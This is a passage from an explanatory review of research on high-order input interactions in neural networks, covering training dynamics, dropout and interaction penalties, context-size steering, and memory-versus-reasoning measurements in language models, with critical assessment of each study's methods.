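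The theoretical distributions matched the measured ones well in image, text and 3D-shape networks. However, the calculation uses the interactions of the finished network, and the researchers chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. The theory therefore describes how interactions change on the way to a known final state, but it doesn't predict which interactions a network will end up with or when the second phase will begin.

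The theory also doesn't distinguish overfitting from useful learning, because it gives a reason for high-order interactions to appear late whether or not they generalize. The derivation doesn't use test data, and a fifth-order interaction from a correct rule would be suppressed in the same way as one that stores a training example.

### Decay and spindle shapes

*Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) describes a later method that tests each interaction separately by checking whether a second network, trained on the test examples, has the same interaction. The earlier VGG-16 figures of over 70% for first-order effects and 32.75% for sixth-order effects come from this test. Using the same test, Zhang and colleagues found that 42.7% of the positive effect carried over, compared with 31.6% of the negative effect.

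Chance agreement could explain part of the decline with order. Ten variables allow only ten first-order interactions but 210 sixth-order ones. Suppose each network had eight of the first-order interactions and 21 of the sixth-order ones, chosen at random and with random signs. About 40% of the first-order interactions would match by chance, but only 5% of the sixth-order ones. Two networks can also differ because they started from different random weights, so it would be useful to compare a pair trained on the same images.

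The sixth-order figure is also a problem for the strong hypothesis. Almost a third of the effect appeared in a network trained on different images, so the effect can't come entirely from answers stored for individual training examples.

Generalizable interactions decline as order increases, which Cheng and colleagues call a decay shape, while non-generalizable ones peak at middle orders, which they call a spindle shape. To test this pattern, they subtracted the distribution at the end of the first phase of training from later distributions. The difference had a spindle shape in VGG-11, VGG-16, AlexNet and BERT-Medium.

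They then disturbed well-trained networks by adding either random noise to the weights or adversarial perturbations to the images. The interactions this created also had a spindle shape and grew with the strength of the disturbance.

Cheng and colleagues separate the two kinds in a real network by fitting the sum of a decay curve and a spindle curve to the total positive and negative strength at each order. The decay curve comes from Ren and colleagues' noise theory. The spindle curve follows the number of possible input sets of each size, with adjustable width and height, and has equal positive and negative totals. In the training runs, the fitted spindle part shrank during the first phase and returned during overfitting.

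In the noise experiments, random disturbances produced a spindle, as expected when most possible sets of inputs are medium-sized. But a stored answer doesn't have to resemble random noise. For example, an exact-match lookup on ten words has a single interaction of order ten, where the spindle is thinnest. The spindle curve also assumes cancellation, because its positive and negative parts are equal, so a good fit isn't independent evidence that memorization causes the cancellation. Cheng and colleagues say their method describes a general trend and can't establish whether any particular interaction generalizes.

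### Overfitting on particular examples

An average over many images could hide a large change in a few of them. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* reports that, in the second phase, high-order interactions with cancelling effects appear on some examples, which the paper calls confusing samples, while the network continues to use simple interactions on the rest.

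The paper ranks examples by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. If an example has a total strength of 3 at order one and 1 at order two, its average order is (3 × 1 + 1 × 2)/4 = 1.25. Adding a strength of 4 at order six would raise it to 29/8, or about 3.6. The paper leaves cancellation out of this measure on the grounds that high-order interactions rarely occur without it.

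Ren and colleagues suggest that a researcher could track the interactions on each example during training and treat a rise in high-order interactions as a sign that the network is overfitting that example. The researcher could then remove the example or stop training on it. With ten variables per image, checking a training set of 50,000 images once would take about 51 million runs of the network, though checking a small sample would take far fewer.

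The best evidence for this idea comes from deliberate labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared 100 mislabelled images with 100 ordinary ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled images. Both groups were compared at the same stage of training, so training time can't explain the difference. But a mislabelled image also conflicts with what the network has learned about its category, so the higher order could reflect that conflict as well as memorization.

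High loss doesn't reliably identify the examples with many high-order, cancelling interactions. In VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, most of the examples with the highest loss had many of these interactions, but others had a high loss because the network had few interactions of any kind for them. The networks also classified some examples with many high-order, cancelling interactions with high confidence, because many low-order effects outweighed the cancelling ones. A per-example interaction measure could therefore provide information that the loss doesn't.

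However, results in the same paper make average order a doubtful sign of memorization. Two networks with similar accuracy but different starting weights had almost entirely different confusing samples. But when the researchers gave two ResNet-56 networks the same first layer, copied from a third network, and trained each on a different set of 1,000 images, the two had similar confusing samples. If high order came from storing particular images, changing the training images should have changed the confusing samples more.

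The confusing samples in these comparisons came from the test images. The networks had not trained on these images, so they had no stored answers for them, yet some of the images had a high average order. An auditor who treated a high average order as proof that a network had memorized an image would wrongly flag these test images.

Cancellation is also common on unseen images. Zhang and colleagues measured it in image classifiers on the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added up the effects within each order, then divided the total size of these sums by the total size of the individual effects. The average ratio was 0.247, so about three quarters of the total effect cancelled within its own order. The uncancelled ratio also counts cancellation between orders, so it can't be higher than this. In language models, the average was 0.376.

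To show that average order detects memorization, researchers would need to compare an image's average order in networks that trained on it and networks that did not. If the order is high in both, the image is confusing for some other reason. If the order is high only in the networks that trained on the image, the measure could work for individual examples, including correctly labelled ones.

### A corpus with only low-order interactions

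Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, also found that networks learn high-order interactions late, but in their experiments these interactions improved predictions on new text. They made copies of a text collection that kept only the interactions among a limited number of tokens, then tested a language model on each copy while training it on the original text.

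An interaction in this sense is a statistical dependence among several tokens that dependences among fewer of them can't explain. The token count includes the hidden token the model has to predict. If "cold" and "feet" together make "nervous" likely, the text contains a three-token interaction, but its order would be two under masking.

To control how many tokens can interact, the researchers built a simplified transformer whose attention weights don't depend on the input. A single layer adds up a separate contribution from each visible token, so it can capture only interactions between the hidden token and one visible token. With more layers, the model squares the output of each layer before passing it to the next. If a and b are the contributions of two visible tokens, the square of a + b contains the product ab, which depends on both tokens jointly, so two layers can capture interactions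 among three tokens, including the hidden one. Each further layer doubles the number of visible tokens that can appear in a product, so n layers can capture interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens.

Rende and colleagues trained these models on real text, then used them to rewrite passages from the test set. They repeatedly masked one token, drew a replacement from the model, and accepted or rejected it by a standard statistical rule. After 20 rounds, the model limited to three-token interactions produced sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

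They then trained an ordinary BERT-like model with four attention blocks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its loss was similar across the copies for about the first 20 epochs. The loss stopped improving on the low-order copies after about 60 epochs but kept improving on the high-order copy.

The same thing happened with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

| Layers in the copying model | Most tokens in one interaction | Loss of the BERT-like model on the copy |
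|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | little change after 10,000 training steps |
| 4 | 9 | improved until about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer GPT-Neo model, which predicts the next token as today's chatbots do, also learned low-order interactions first. Its loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps, but its loss on the higher-order copies kept falling.

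The late improvement was useful because the copies came from passages that the model hadn't trained on, so memorizing training sentences would do little to help it predict the copies. Real language plausibly contains many such dependencies, since the right word can depend on who is speaking, what happened earlier and how the sentence began. The copying models also predicted real test stories better when they allowed interactions among more tokens, although the models with more layers also had more parameters.

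For an artificial task, Rende and colleagues generated sequences of 20 tokens from a rule that contained only four-token interactions, and calculated the best loss a model could reach with interactions among two, three or four tokens. A three-layer model's loss levelled off first at the best two-token value and then at the best three-token value, before the model learned the correct four-token interactions.

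The text experiments have some weaknesses. The rewriting started from real passages, so a low-order copy may keep traces of higher-order structure. Rende and colleagues found similar losses after 20 and 70 rounds of rewriting, but they can't rule out such traces. They also made some copies with a fully trained BERT-like model, and a network of the same type might improve on those copies partly by acquiring the same quirks. The 33-token copy of TinyStories doesn't have the second problem, because it came from the simplified architecture.

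### What the timing can and can't show

In both lines of research, networks learn low orders first, as the work on staircases and minimum-degree bias would suggest. The two groups disagree about the role of the higher orders that come later, but they also measure different things. Zhang's group measures how masking parts of one input changes a network's output. Rende and colleagues measure how well a network predicts text whose statistical structure has a known limit, but don't measure the network's AND interactions. A network could predict the 33-token copy well and still respond to masking mainly through low-order effects.

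The training conditions differ too. Zhang's group trained image classifiers for hundreds of epochs, until test and training loss were far apart, whereas the BERT-like model was still improving on new text. High-order interactions could help while there are still real patterns to learn, then store individual examples once no such patterns are left. Test accuracy rose during the second phase, which fits this explanation because it suggests that useful learning and overfitting overlap.

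A correlation over training time can't show whether high-order interactions cause poor generalization. Complex patterns take longer to learn whether they are real or accidental, and overfitting tends to come late for separate reasons. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analysed large networks with one hidden layer and found that they learn useful features on one time scale and overfit on a slower one. In such a network, anything else that grows slowly during training would also correlate with the loss gap.

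In other settings, networks generalize during the late phase, so late changes are not always overfitting. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes a fast phase of fitting the training data, then a slow phase of compression that is essential for generalization, and includes grokking as an example.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training networks on too few examples of Rende and colleagues' four-token rule, so that they overfit, and measuring the AND interactions throughout training. Because the correct interactions are known in that task, researchers could check whether overfitting adds interactions of a higher order than the rule or false interactions of the same order.

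As of December 2026, no group other than Zhang's appears to have published a replication of the two phases, and the follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 come from the same group. The pattern has appeared in many architectures, but always with similar methods for choosing variables, masking them and extracting sparse interactions. Researchers could also look for it in fine-tuned language models. To test whether the order itself affects generalization, they have to change it directly, as Deng and colleagues did by training networks to favour or avoid particular context sizes.

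## Training networks to favour or avoid high-order interactions

Researchers can test whether high-order interactions cause poor generalization by training networks on the same data, some to favour these interactions and others to avoid them. If order affects generalization, the networks should generalize differently. But the training method can also change how well a network fits its training data and how confident it is, so a difference in generalization may not be due to the interactions.

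### How dropout weakens high-order effects

At each training step, dropout switches off random hidden neurons (activation dropout) or sets random input variables to zero (input dropout). Lengerich and colleagues showed that dropout also weakens interactions between inputs, high-order ones most.

Suppose an effect appears only when k particular inputs are all present, and input dropout removes each input independently with probability p. Each input survives with probability 1 − p, so all k survive with probability

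(1 − p)^k.

| Order k | Survival probability at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | about 3.1% |

With a dropout rate of 50%, a first-order effect reaches the network intact 16 times as often as a fifth-order one. The training signal for the fifth-order effect is therefore 16 times weaker, as if the network had a lower learning rate for high orders. More training data doesn't remove this bias, because dropout changes the examples themselves.

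This decay only partly cancels the growth in the number of possible sets at higher orders, although Lengerich and colleagues say that it effectively cancels it. With 25 inputs, the number of sets peaks at orders 12 and 13, and multiplying the number at each order k by 0.5^k moves the peak to order 8. A network trained with dropout can still find many complex patterns that fit by chance.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contains a similar result for context size. If dropout leaves 50 of 100 inputs, a pair of inputs can appear with at most 48 others. The pair's effects in larger contexts disappear, while its effects in small contexts change only slightly.

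### Networks trained on pure noise

Lengerich and colleagues tested which interactions a network learns when there is no pattern to find. They generated 1,500 examples with 25 random input features and random target values, then trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on them. Every effect these networks learn is spurious, and they can fit the targets only by memorizing them.

The researchers measured the order of interactions by fitting boosted decision trees to the network's outputs. They began with trees that could use only one feature, then explained what was left with trees that could combine two features, and so on. This measure resembles Fourier coefficients more than AND interactions, because it averages over the whole range of inputs. In tests on networks that computed a known product, it overestimated high-order interactions with only 100 samples but was much more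 accurate with 10,000.

The networks learned interactions even though the data contained none. Input dropout and activation dropout both reduced these interactions, especially the high-order ones, so low-order interactions made up a growing share of the rest. In wider networks with 128 neurons per layer, activation dropout made little difference, but input dropout still worked well.

This experiment, from outside Quanshi Zhang's group, shows that a training method can suppress the high-order effects a network learns from noise. It doesn't show that memorization has to be high-order, because the first-order effects in these networks were just as spurious as the third-order ones. Someone who looked only for high-order effects would have missed the first-order ones.

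### When the correct answer depends on interactions

Dropout also weakens interactions that a network needs. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict demand for New York's shared bicycles, which follows hourly, daily and weekly cycles that interact. The best dropout rate was zero, and networks with high rates made worse predictions on new data.

In another test, they added k random numbers to each document in a collection of newsgroup posts and created a new category, which was the correct label whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. This trend is weak evidence, because with k = 3 accuracy stayed between 39% and 41% at every dropout rate from 0 to 0.5.

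Weight decay only modestly affected the order of interactions in the noise experiment, and under strong weight decay the networks gave the same output for every input. Yet weight decay removed memorized answers in the modular addition experiments, where no interaction can have an order above two. A training method can therefore reduce memorization without lowering the order of interactions.

### Penalizing every interaction

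In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, another study from Quanshi Zhang's group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) directly penalized interactions between hidden neurons in one layer. They added a term to the training loss that grows with the strength of these interactions. They used only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that the networks would overfit.

AlexNet's test accuracy rose from 66.2% without the penalty to 70.0% with a penalty weight of 500, then fell to 64.3% with a weight of 1,000. Ordinary dropout gave 67.5%. Weakening interactions can thus help a network generalize, but weakening them too much prevents it from fitting the real patterns. The improvement isn't evidence against high-order interactions in particular, because the penalty covered all context sizes and small contexts supplied most of the interaction strength in the networks the researchers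 examined.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of the training images wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted almost all of them. Interactions between image regions were stronger on the mislabelled images than on ordinary ones, by 68% for handwritten digits, 81% for photographs of faces, and only 12% for Tiny-ImageNet. They didn't report whether their penalty stopped networks from memorizing the wrong labels, which would have connected the two results.

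In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) used a penalty that doesn't require masking. It swaps the value of one feature between two real examples. If that feature acts independently of the others, the swap doesn't change the sum of the network's two outputs. Any change in the sum comes from an interaction, and the penalty is the square of that change.

On a dataset of California house prices with eight features, a mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the test error only from 0.370 to 0.378. The strongest penalty removed nearly all of it but raised the error to 0.470. Most of the interactions were evidently unnecessary, but some captured real structure. On small datasets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy.

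Di Cecco also found that an interaction's size in an ordinary network barely predicted whether a penalized network would keep it. Researchers who measure interactions only after training may therefore find strong ones that the network could easily do without. However, an interaction that the network doesn't need isn't necessarily a stored answer, and the penalty treats all orders above one alike. The experiments also covered only small networks on tabular data.

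### Why ordinary networks show a U-shape

Deng and colleagues tried to control the complexity of interactions, which they measure by context size, the number of other variables visible. They started from a pattern they had found in ordinary networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tabular data. Two variables usually have a strong joint effect when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other variables are visible, and a weak one when about half are. This U-shaped curve appears by the tenth epoch and lasts for the rest of training.

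They explain the dip by the number of possible contexts. With 12 variables, a pair has ten others around it. There is one context with none of them and one with all ten, but there are 252 contexts of size five. If the training signals from different contexts are independent and average zero, they largely cancel when there are many of them. For n variables and context size m, the strength of learning is then proportional to

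(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m).

With n = 12, the formula gives 11 for the empty context, about 0.4 for a context of size five and 1 for size ten. It matches the measured curves well, but only after the researchers replace n with a smaller number, which they justify by arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly.

Cancellation also affects the measurement, which averages a pair's effect over contexts before taking the absolute value. So a low value in the middle could mean that the pair's effect is strong but changes sign between contexts.

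Counting variables gives a different curve, which falls at high orders. For example, Zhang and colleagues found so few interactions of orders 8 to 10 when they compared language models in 2026 that they drew no strong conclusions about them. Both curves can describe the same network. Suppose a pair of variables has an AND interaction of +1, and each of the ten other variables forms a third-order interaction of −0.2 with that pair. With m other variables visible, the pair's joint effect is

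1 − 0.2m.

This is +1 when no other variables are visible, 0 when five are visible and −1 when all ten are visible. Its absolute value follows a U-shape, although no interaction has an order above three.

### Two losses that change the preferred context size

Deng and colleagues steer a network by comparing its scores on two masked versions of the same input. One version shows a random set S₁ containing a fraction r₁ of the variables, and the other shows a larger set S₂ that contains S₁ and makes up a fraction r₂. The steering signal is the average of

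v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁).

If the fully masked score is zero and every variable contributes independently, showing twice as many variables doubles the average score, and the signal is zero. Any nonzero signal then comes from interactions. The researchers add one or both of two losses to the usual training loss. An encouraging loss trains the network to classify the input from this signal alone, and a suppressing loss trains it to make its predictions from the signal as uncertain as possible.

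They compared four kinds of network:

- **Normal:** no additional loss.
- **Small-context:** suppresses the signal between 70% and 100% visible.
- **Mid-context:** encourages the signal between 30% and 70% visible.
- **Large-context:** suppresses the signal between 0% and 50% visible.

The paper calls the last three networks "low-order", "mid-order" and "high-order", but the names above match what the paper measures. The measured context sizes shifted as intended.

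The two suppressing losses also affect how many variables interactions contain, though less selectively. With many variables, an AND interaction of order k contributes about 1 − 0.7^(k−1) of its effect to the signal that small-context training suppresses. This share is 0% for single variables, 30% for pairs, 51% for triples and 76% for order five, so the training discourages even pairs.

In large-context training, r₁ is zero, so the signal is the rise in the score when half the variables become visible. An interaction of order k contributes 0.5^k of its effect to this rise, the same factor as in the dropout calculation. But this loss trains the network to be unable to answer correctly when half its inputs are missing, which is the opposite of what dropout does.

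### Smaller loss gaps, similar accuracy

The table shows Deng and colleagues' results for AlexNet. The test loss is the sum of the training loss and the gap. The accuracies come from an earlier version of the study, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which trained the same kinds of network with the same settings.

| Dataset and network | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
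|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small-context | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 | 86.97% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 88.52% |
| CIFAR-10, large-context | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 88.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small-context | 0.188 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 58.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, normal | 0.016 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 56.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, large-context | 0.027 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 56.12% |

The gap was smallest for small-context networks and largest for large-context ones. The ranking was the same for VGG-16 on both datasets. Deng and colleagues conclude that small contexts help a network generalize and large contexts help it fit the training data.

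The gap is smaller partly because the small-context network fit the training data less well. Its training loss on CIFAR-10 was more than 20 times that of the normal network. But its test loss was also lower, which a poorer fit alone doesn't explain. Its accuracy was slightly lower too, so it probably made about as many mistakes but was less confident in them. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. An image adds 4.6 if the network gives the correct category a probability of 1%, but 2.3 if it gives 10%.

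The normal and large-context networks allow a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10 because they fitted the training data equally well. The large-context network had a much larger gap but almost the same accuracy. Here, too, the training method seems to have changed the network's confidence more than its accuracy.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the final accuracies were "surprisingly close" and attribute this to a trade-off between fitting and generalizing. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the small-context AlexNet beat the normal one by 2.7 percentage points, while the small-context VGG-16 did slightly worse than the normal one.

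### Robustness and global structure

Steering had a much larger effect on how well networks withstood adversarial perturbations. This table shows accuracy under attack for networks with five and eight layers:

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | TV news, 5 layers | TV news, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-context | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
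| Mid-context | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| Large-context | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

Deng and colleagues (2021) report the same figures and explain that the small- and large-context networks in this test were trained with both losses at once, so they were steered more strongly than the image classifiers. They also note that the complexity of interactions doesn't fully determine robustness. Fragility isn't a sign of memorization either, because even a perfect parity rule is fragile.

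Large-context networks also seemed to use an object's overall shape more. Deng and colleagues hid either random patches of images, which breaks up the shape, or the images' outer edges, which leaves the centre intact. Large-context networks did much better with the centre intact, while small-context networks did about equally well either way, and sometimes better with random patches hidden.

If large-context effects capture the shape of a horse or a car, they can help on new images, which is evidence against treating them as stored answers. However, the loss had trained large-context networks to be unsure when random patches were missing, which could explain part of their poor performance in the random-patch test even if they made no special use of shape.

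### Did large-context networks memorize more?

In the steering experiments, researchers changed the context sizes a network relies on, and its loss gap and robustness changed too. They didn't count memorized answers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

The normal and large-context AlexNets both had test accuracies of about 88.6% on CIFAR-10, and their average training loss of 0.004 implies training accuracies above 99%. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct category a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69, so each network can have misclassified at most about 0.6% of its training images. The difference of about 11 percentage points between training and test accuracy is an estimate of the share of training images that each network got right only because it had trained on them.

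By this estimate, the large-context network memorized no more than the normal one, despite its larger loss gap. The estimate assumes that the losses and accuracies, which come from separate papers, describe equivalent networks. It is also inconclusive for the small-context network, whose training loss is compatible with any training accuracy from about 87% to 100%.

A better test would be to give some training images wrong labels, train all four kinds of network, and count how many wrong labels each one reproduces, as Doshi and colleagues did for weight decay and dropout. If complex interactions are necessary for memorization, small-context networks should reproduce fewer of the wrong labels while staying just as accurate on new images. If they reproduce just as many, they must be storing the labels through simpler interactions.

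## Interaction measurements in large language models

Large language models are so expensive to train that researchers can rarely train several versions and compare them, as they did with small image classifiers. Instead, they measure interactions in finished models or track how interactions change during fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a particular task. Quanshi Zhang's group has published three such studies. The researchers did not know which answers the models had memorized in any of the three, so they relied on indirect signs: whether an effect depends on information in the prompt, when it appears during fine-tuning, and whether other models have it too.

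### Splitting a prediction into memory and reasoning

In 2024, Lou and colleagues tried to calculate how much of a model's prediction comes from memory and how much from reasoning. They acknowledged that the two have no clear boundary, since a model must also memorize the logic it reasons with. They therefore drew a narrower distinction between what a model predicts without the relevant information in its prompt and what changes when the prompt supplies it.

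Each prompt has a premise, such as "Caren works as a teacher", and a question, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". The score is the log odds of the right next word, here "teacher". The researchers remove the premise and measure the interactions among ten words of the question. Any remaining support for "teacher" must come from training, and they call this support foundational memorization.

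They then put the premise back. Some of the resulting change may be an accident of wording, so they also write nine other versions of the prompt that should have the same answer. Two add an irrelevant detail, such as that Caren likes singing, two rephrase the premise, and five change a name. For each set of question words, this gives three parts:

- foundational memory = effect in the question alone
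- in-context reasoning = average effect in the ten full prompts − effect in the question alone
- chaotic memory = effect in the original full prompt − average effect in the ten full prompts

The three parts add up to the effect in the original prompt. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Question words | Question alone | Original prompt | Average of ten | Foundational memory | Reasoning | Chaotic memory |
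|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Emily", "works" | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| "colleague", "Caren", "Emily" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

The reasoning share is the sum of the absolute values of the reasoning parts divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the parts. Here it is 2.3/4.2, or 55%. The second interaction's memory and reasoning parts nearly cancel, so it has almost no effect on the final prediction, but it makes up half of the total. The share therefore doesn't show what fraction of the answer came from reasoning.

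Lou and colleagues reported these averages for three models that are now several generations old:

| Model | Reasoning share (± standard deviation) | Chaotic memory | Foundational memory (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 39.12% ± 7.04% | 7.37% | 53.51% |
| LLaMA-7B | 42.82% ± 3.30% | 7.57% | 49.61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.24% ± 7.09% | 7.81% | 46.95% |

The increase from OPT-1.3B to GPT-3.5-Turbo is smaller than either model's standard deviation, and the study used only ten original prompts, all written by the researchers. The researchers also don't explain how they masked words in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their method was to replace a word's embedding inside the model, which OpenAI's public interface didn't allow.

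### Memory at every order

Lou and colleagues found memory effects at every order when they gave the models only the question, whereas the strong hypothesis predicts mostly high-order effects.

Their most detailed example involves a low-order interaction. The prompt describes Peter as a pianist and Emily as his apprentice, and ends with "Emily plays the". The interaction between "Emily" and "plays" strongly favoured "piano", and the researchers attributed 76% of its effect to foundational memory. When they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", the name of a famous violinist, the model answered "violin". An auditor who looked for memory only among high-order interactions would have missed this two-word association.

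However, this association isn't necessarily a memorized lookup. A model could learn from thousands of different sentences that "plays the" often precedes "piano", and the pattern would carry over to new sentences. Lou and colleagues give the fact that the sun rises in the east as an example of foundational memory. Their method tests whether information came from the prompt or from training, not whether the model looked up an answer or computed it.

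The method would count the whole answer to "17 + 26 =" as memory, even if the model added the digits and carried the one, because the prompt has no premise to remove. Conversely, a model given "Kate lives in Paris. James lives in the same city as Kate" could answer "Paris" by copying the only city mentioned, and the method would count this as reasoning. In seven of the ten original prompts, the premise contains the answer or a closely related word, such as "pianist" for "piano".

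### Why reasoning may look simpler than memory

Lou and colleagues found that premises mainly weakened memory effects, especially high-order ones, and strengthened or reversed the sign of a few low-order ones. They conclude that the model uses the premise to filter out irrelevant memories. The finding would support the link between memory and high-order interactions, but the method itself could produce much of the pattern.

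Only words from the question count towards an interaction's order, although every reasoning effect also depends on the premise. Suppose we treat the whole premise as one extra variable, P. For AND interactions, the change in a set's effect when P becomes visible is

I(S with P visible) − I(S with P hidden) = I(S and P together).

An effect the researchers record as second-order reasoning is therefore at least third-order. Memory effects don't need this correction, so the comparison makes reasoning look simpler than it is.

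The averaging creates another bias, because the researchers average the full prompts over ten wordings but use only one wording of the question alone. If an interaction in the question alone has an effect of +0.5 only because of how the question happens to be worded, and its average over the ten full prompts is zero, the definitions give a memory effect of +0.5 and a reasoning effect of −0.5. The premise appears to have removed a memory, although no reasoning took place. High-order interactions are especially prone to this because they amplify small fluctuations in the output. Averaging the question alone over several wordings too would show how much of the result remains.

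### Interactions during fine-tuning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from examples of prompts and desired responses. They used seven combinations of model and dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
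| Unilaw-R1-Data | legal questions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | over 15,000 instructions and responses written by people | Gemma-3-4B |

The researchers compared the interactions at each stage with those before fine-tuning. Most of the interactions that the models lost during fine-tuning disappeared within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. These were mainly high-order, and their positive and negative effects cancelled almost completely. The models gained few new interactions during this stage. Later they gained many, again mostly high-order and cancelling, while the gap between test loss and training loss grew. The researchers describe the correlation with the loss gap as strong but don't give a coefficient.

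The interactions that survived throughout were mostly low-order and cancelled each other out less. In most cases, more than half of their total strength also appeared, with the same signs, in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. This was true of almost none of the removed interactions.

This sequence resembles the two phases in smaller networks, but a fine-tuned model doesn't start from random weights. The early losses could partly reflect the model learning what kind of response to give. The researchers scored only the first token of the desired response. Before fine-tuning, a chat model might begin with a polite sentence instead of an emotion label, and many small effects could raise or lower the label's score. For legal and open-ended questions, the first token may just be an opening word that carries little information about the answer.

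The definition of a preserved interaction also favours the result. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the strength threshold at every measurement. If it dips below and returns, it counts as new. Weak interactions that fluctuate around the threshold therefore count as removed or new, even if fine-tuning hardly changed them.

The researchers also checked how well each group of interactions alone predicted the target token. The preserved interactions and those that emerged early gave a lower test loss than the removed ones and those that emerged late. But this check mostly repeats the finding about cancellation. If a group's effects cancel completely, the log odds are zero, so the probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69, whatever patterns the group contains.

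Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may have limited value because the useful stage is so short. Their training schedule doesn't support this. Each step used 64 examples, so one pass through all 58,000 GoEmotions comments would take about 900 steps. The useful stage covered about one pass, and the models then saw the same comments repeatedly, for 30 passes in total. Repeating old examples can cause overfitting even if new ones would have helped. To find out whether more data helps, the researchers would have to give the model new examples after step 1,000.

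### When the loss gap grows but accuracy holds

A growing loss gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives more wrong answers. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so it rises when the model finds the reference solution less likely. After ten passes through the data, test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high as after three, but accuracy on the main test had hardly changed:

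| Accuracy test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Six less familiar test sets, average | 60.2% | 58.1% |

Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorization. They argue that a problem usually has several valid solutions, and the overtrained model becomes too sure of one. It then gives the reference solution a low probability even when it reaches the right answer another way. The model did slightly worse on altered prompts and unfamiliar problems, which suggests that the extra training did some harm, but it could still solve most new problems.

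The interactions that appear late in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could therefore come from growing overconfidence as well as from stored answers. To separate the two, researchers could add wrong labels to the fine-tuning data and compare the interactions on memorized errors with those on other examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used suitable data but measured attention patterns and internal representations instead of interactions. In that study, flipping 40% of the labels on restaurant and business reviews lowered Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while adding typing errors at the same rate lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. The paper also describes work by Tänzer and colleagues (2022), in which BERT fitted the general pattern in noisy data, then plateaued, and later memorized the noise. That result supports the idea that memorization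 comes late in fine-tuning, but not the idea that it needs high-order interactions.

### Interactions that different models share

In 2026, Lou and colleagues compared interactions across 16 language models from families including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Falcon. They measured the interactions among ten words in each of 40 sentences, 20 from financial texts and 20 from WikiText-103. They counted an interaction as shared by a pair of models if it appeared in both with the same sign.

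Interactions shared by both models were mostly low-order and tended to raise the score of the predicted word. Those found in only one model were more often high-order, and their effects largely cancelled out. A model typically had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt and 58 to 78 unshared ones, but the shared ones were much stronger on average.

Two models would share some interactions by chance. Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions. If each model had 80 of them, chosen at random and with random signs, the two would share about 1.6 on average. The reported range runs from close to this number to far above it. As with the image classifiers, chance matches can be more common at low orders.

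The researchers also calculated how much of the score comes from shared interactions:

κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of other effects|).

κ was between 61% and 77% for the more advanced models and lower for older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. But κ adds up positive and negative effects within each group before comparing the groups, so effects that cancel each other barely change it. If a model has shared effects totalling +3 and other effects of +10 and −9, κ is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, even though the shared effects make up only 14% of the total strength.

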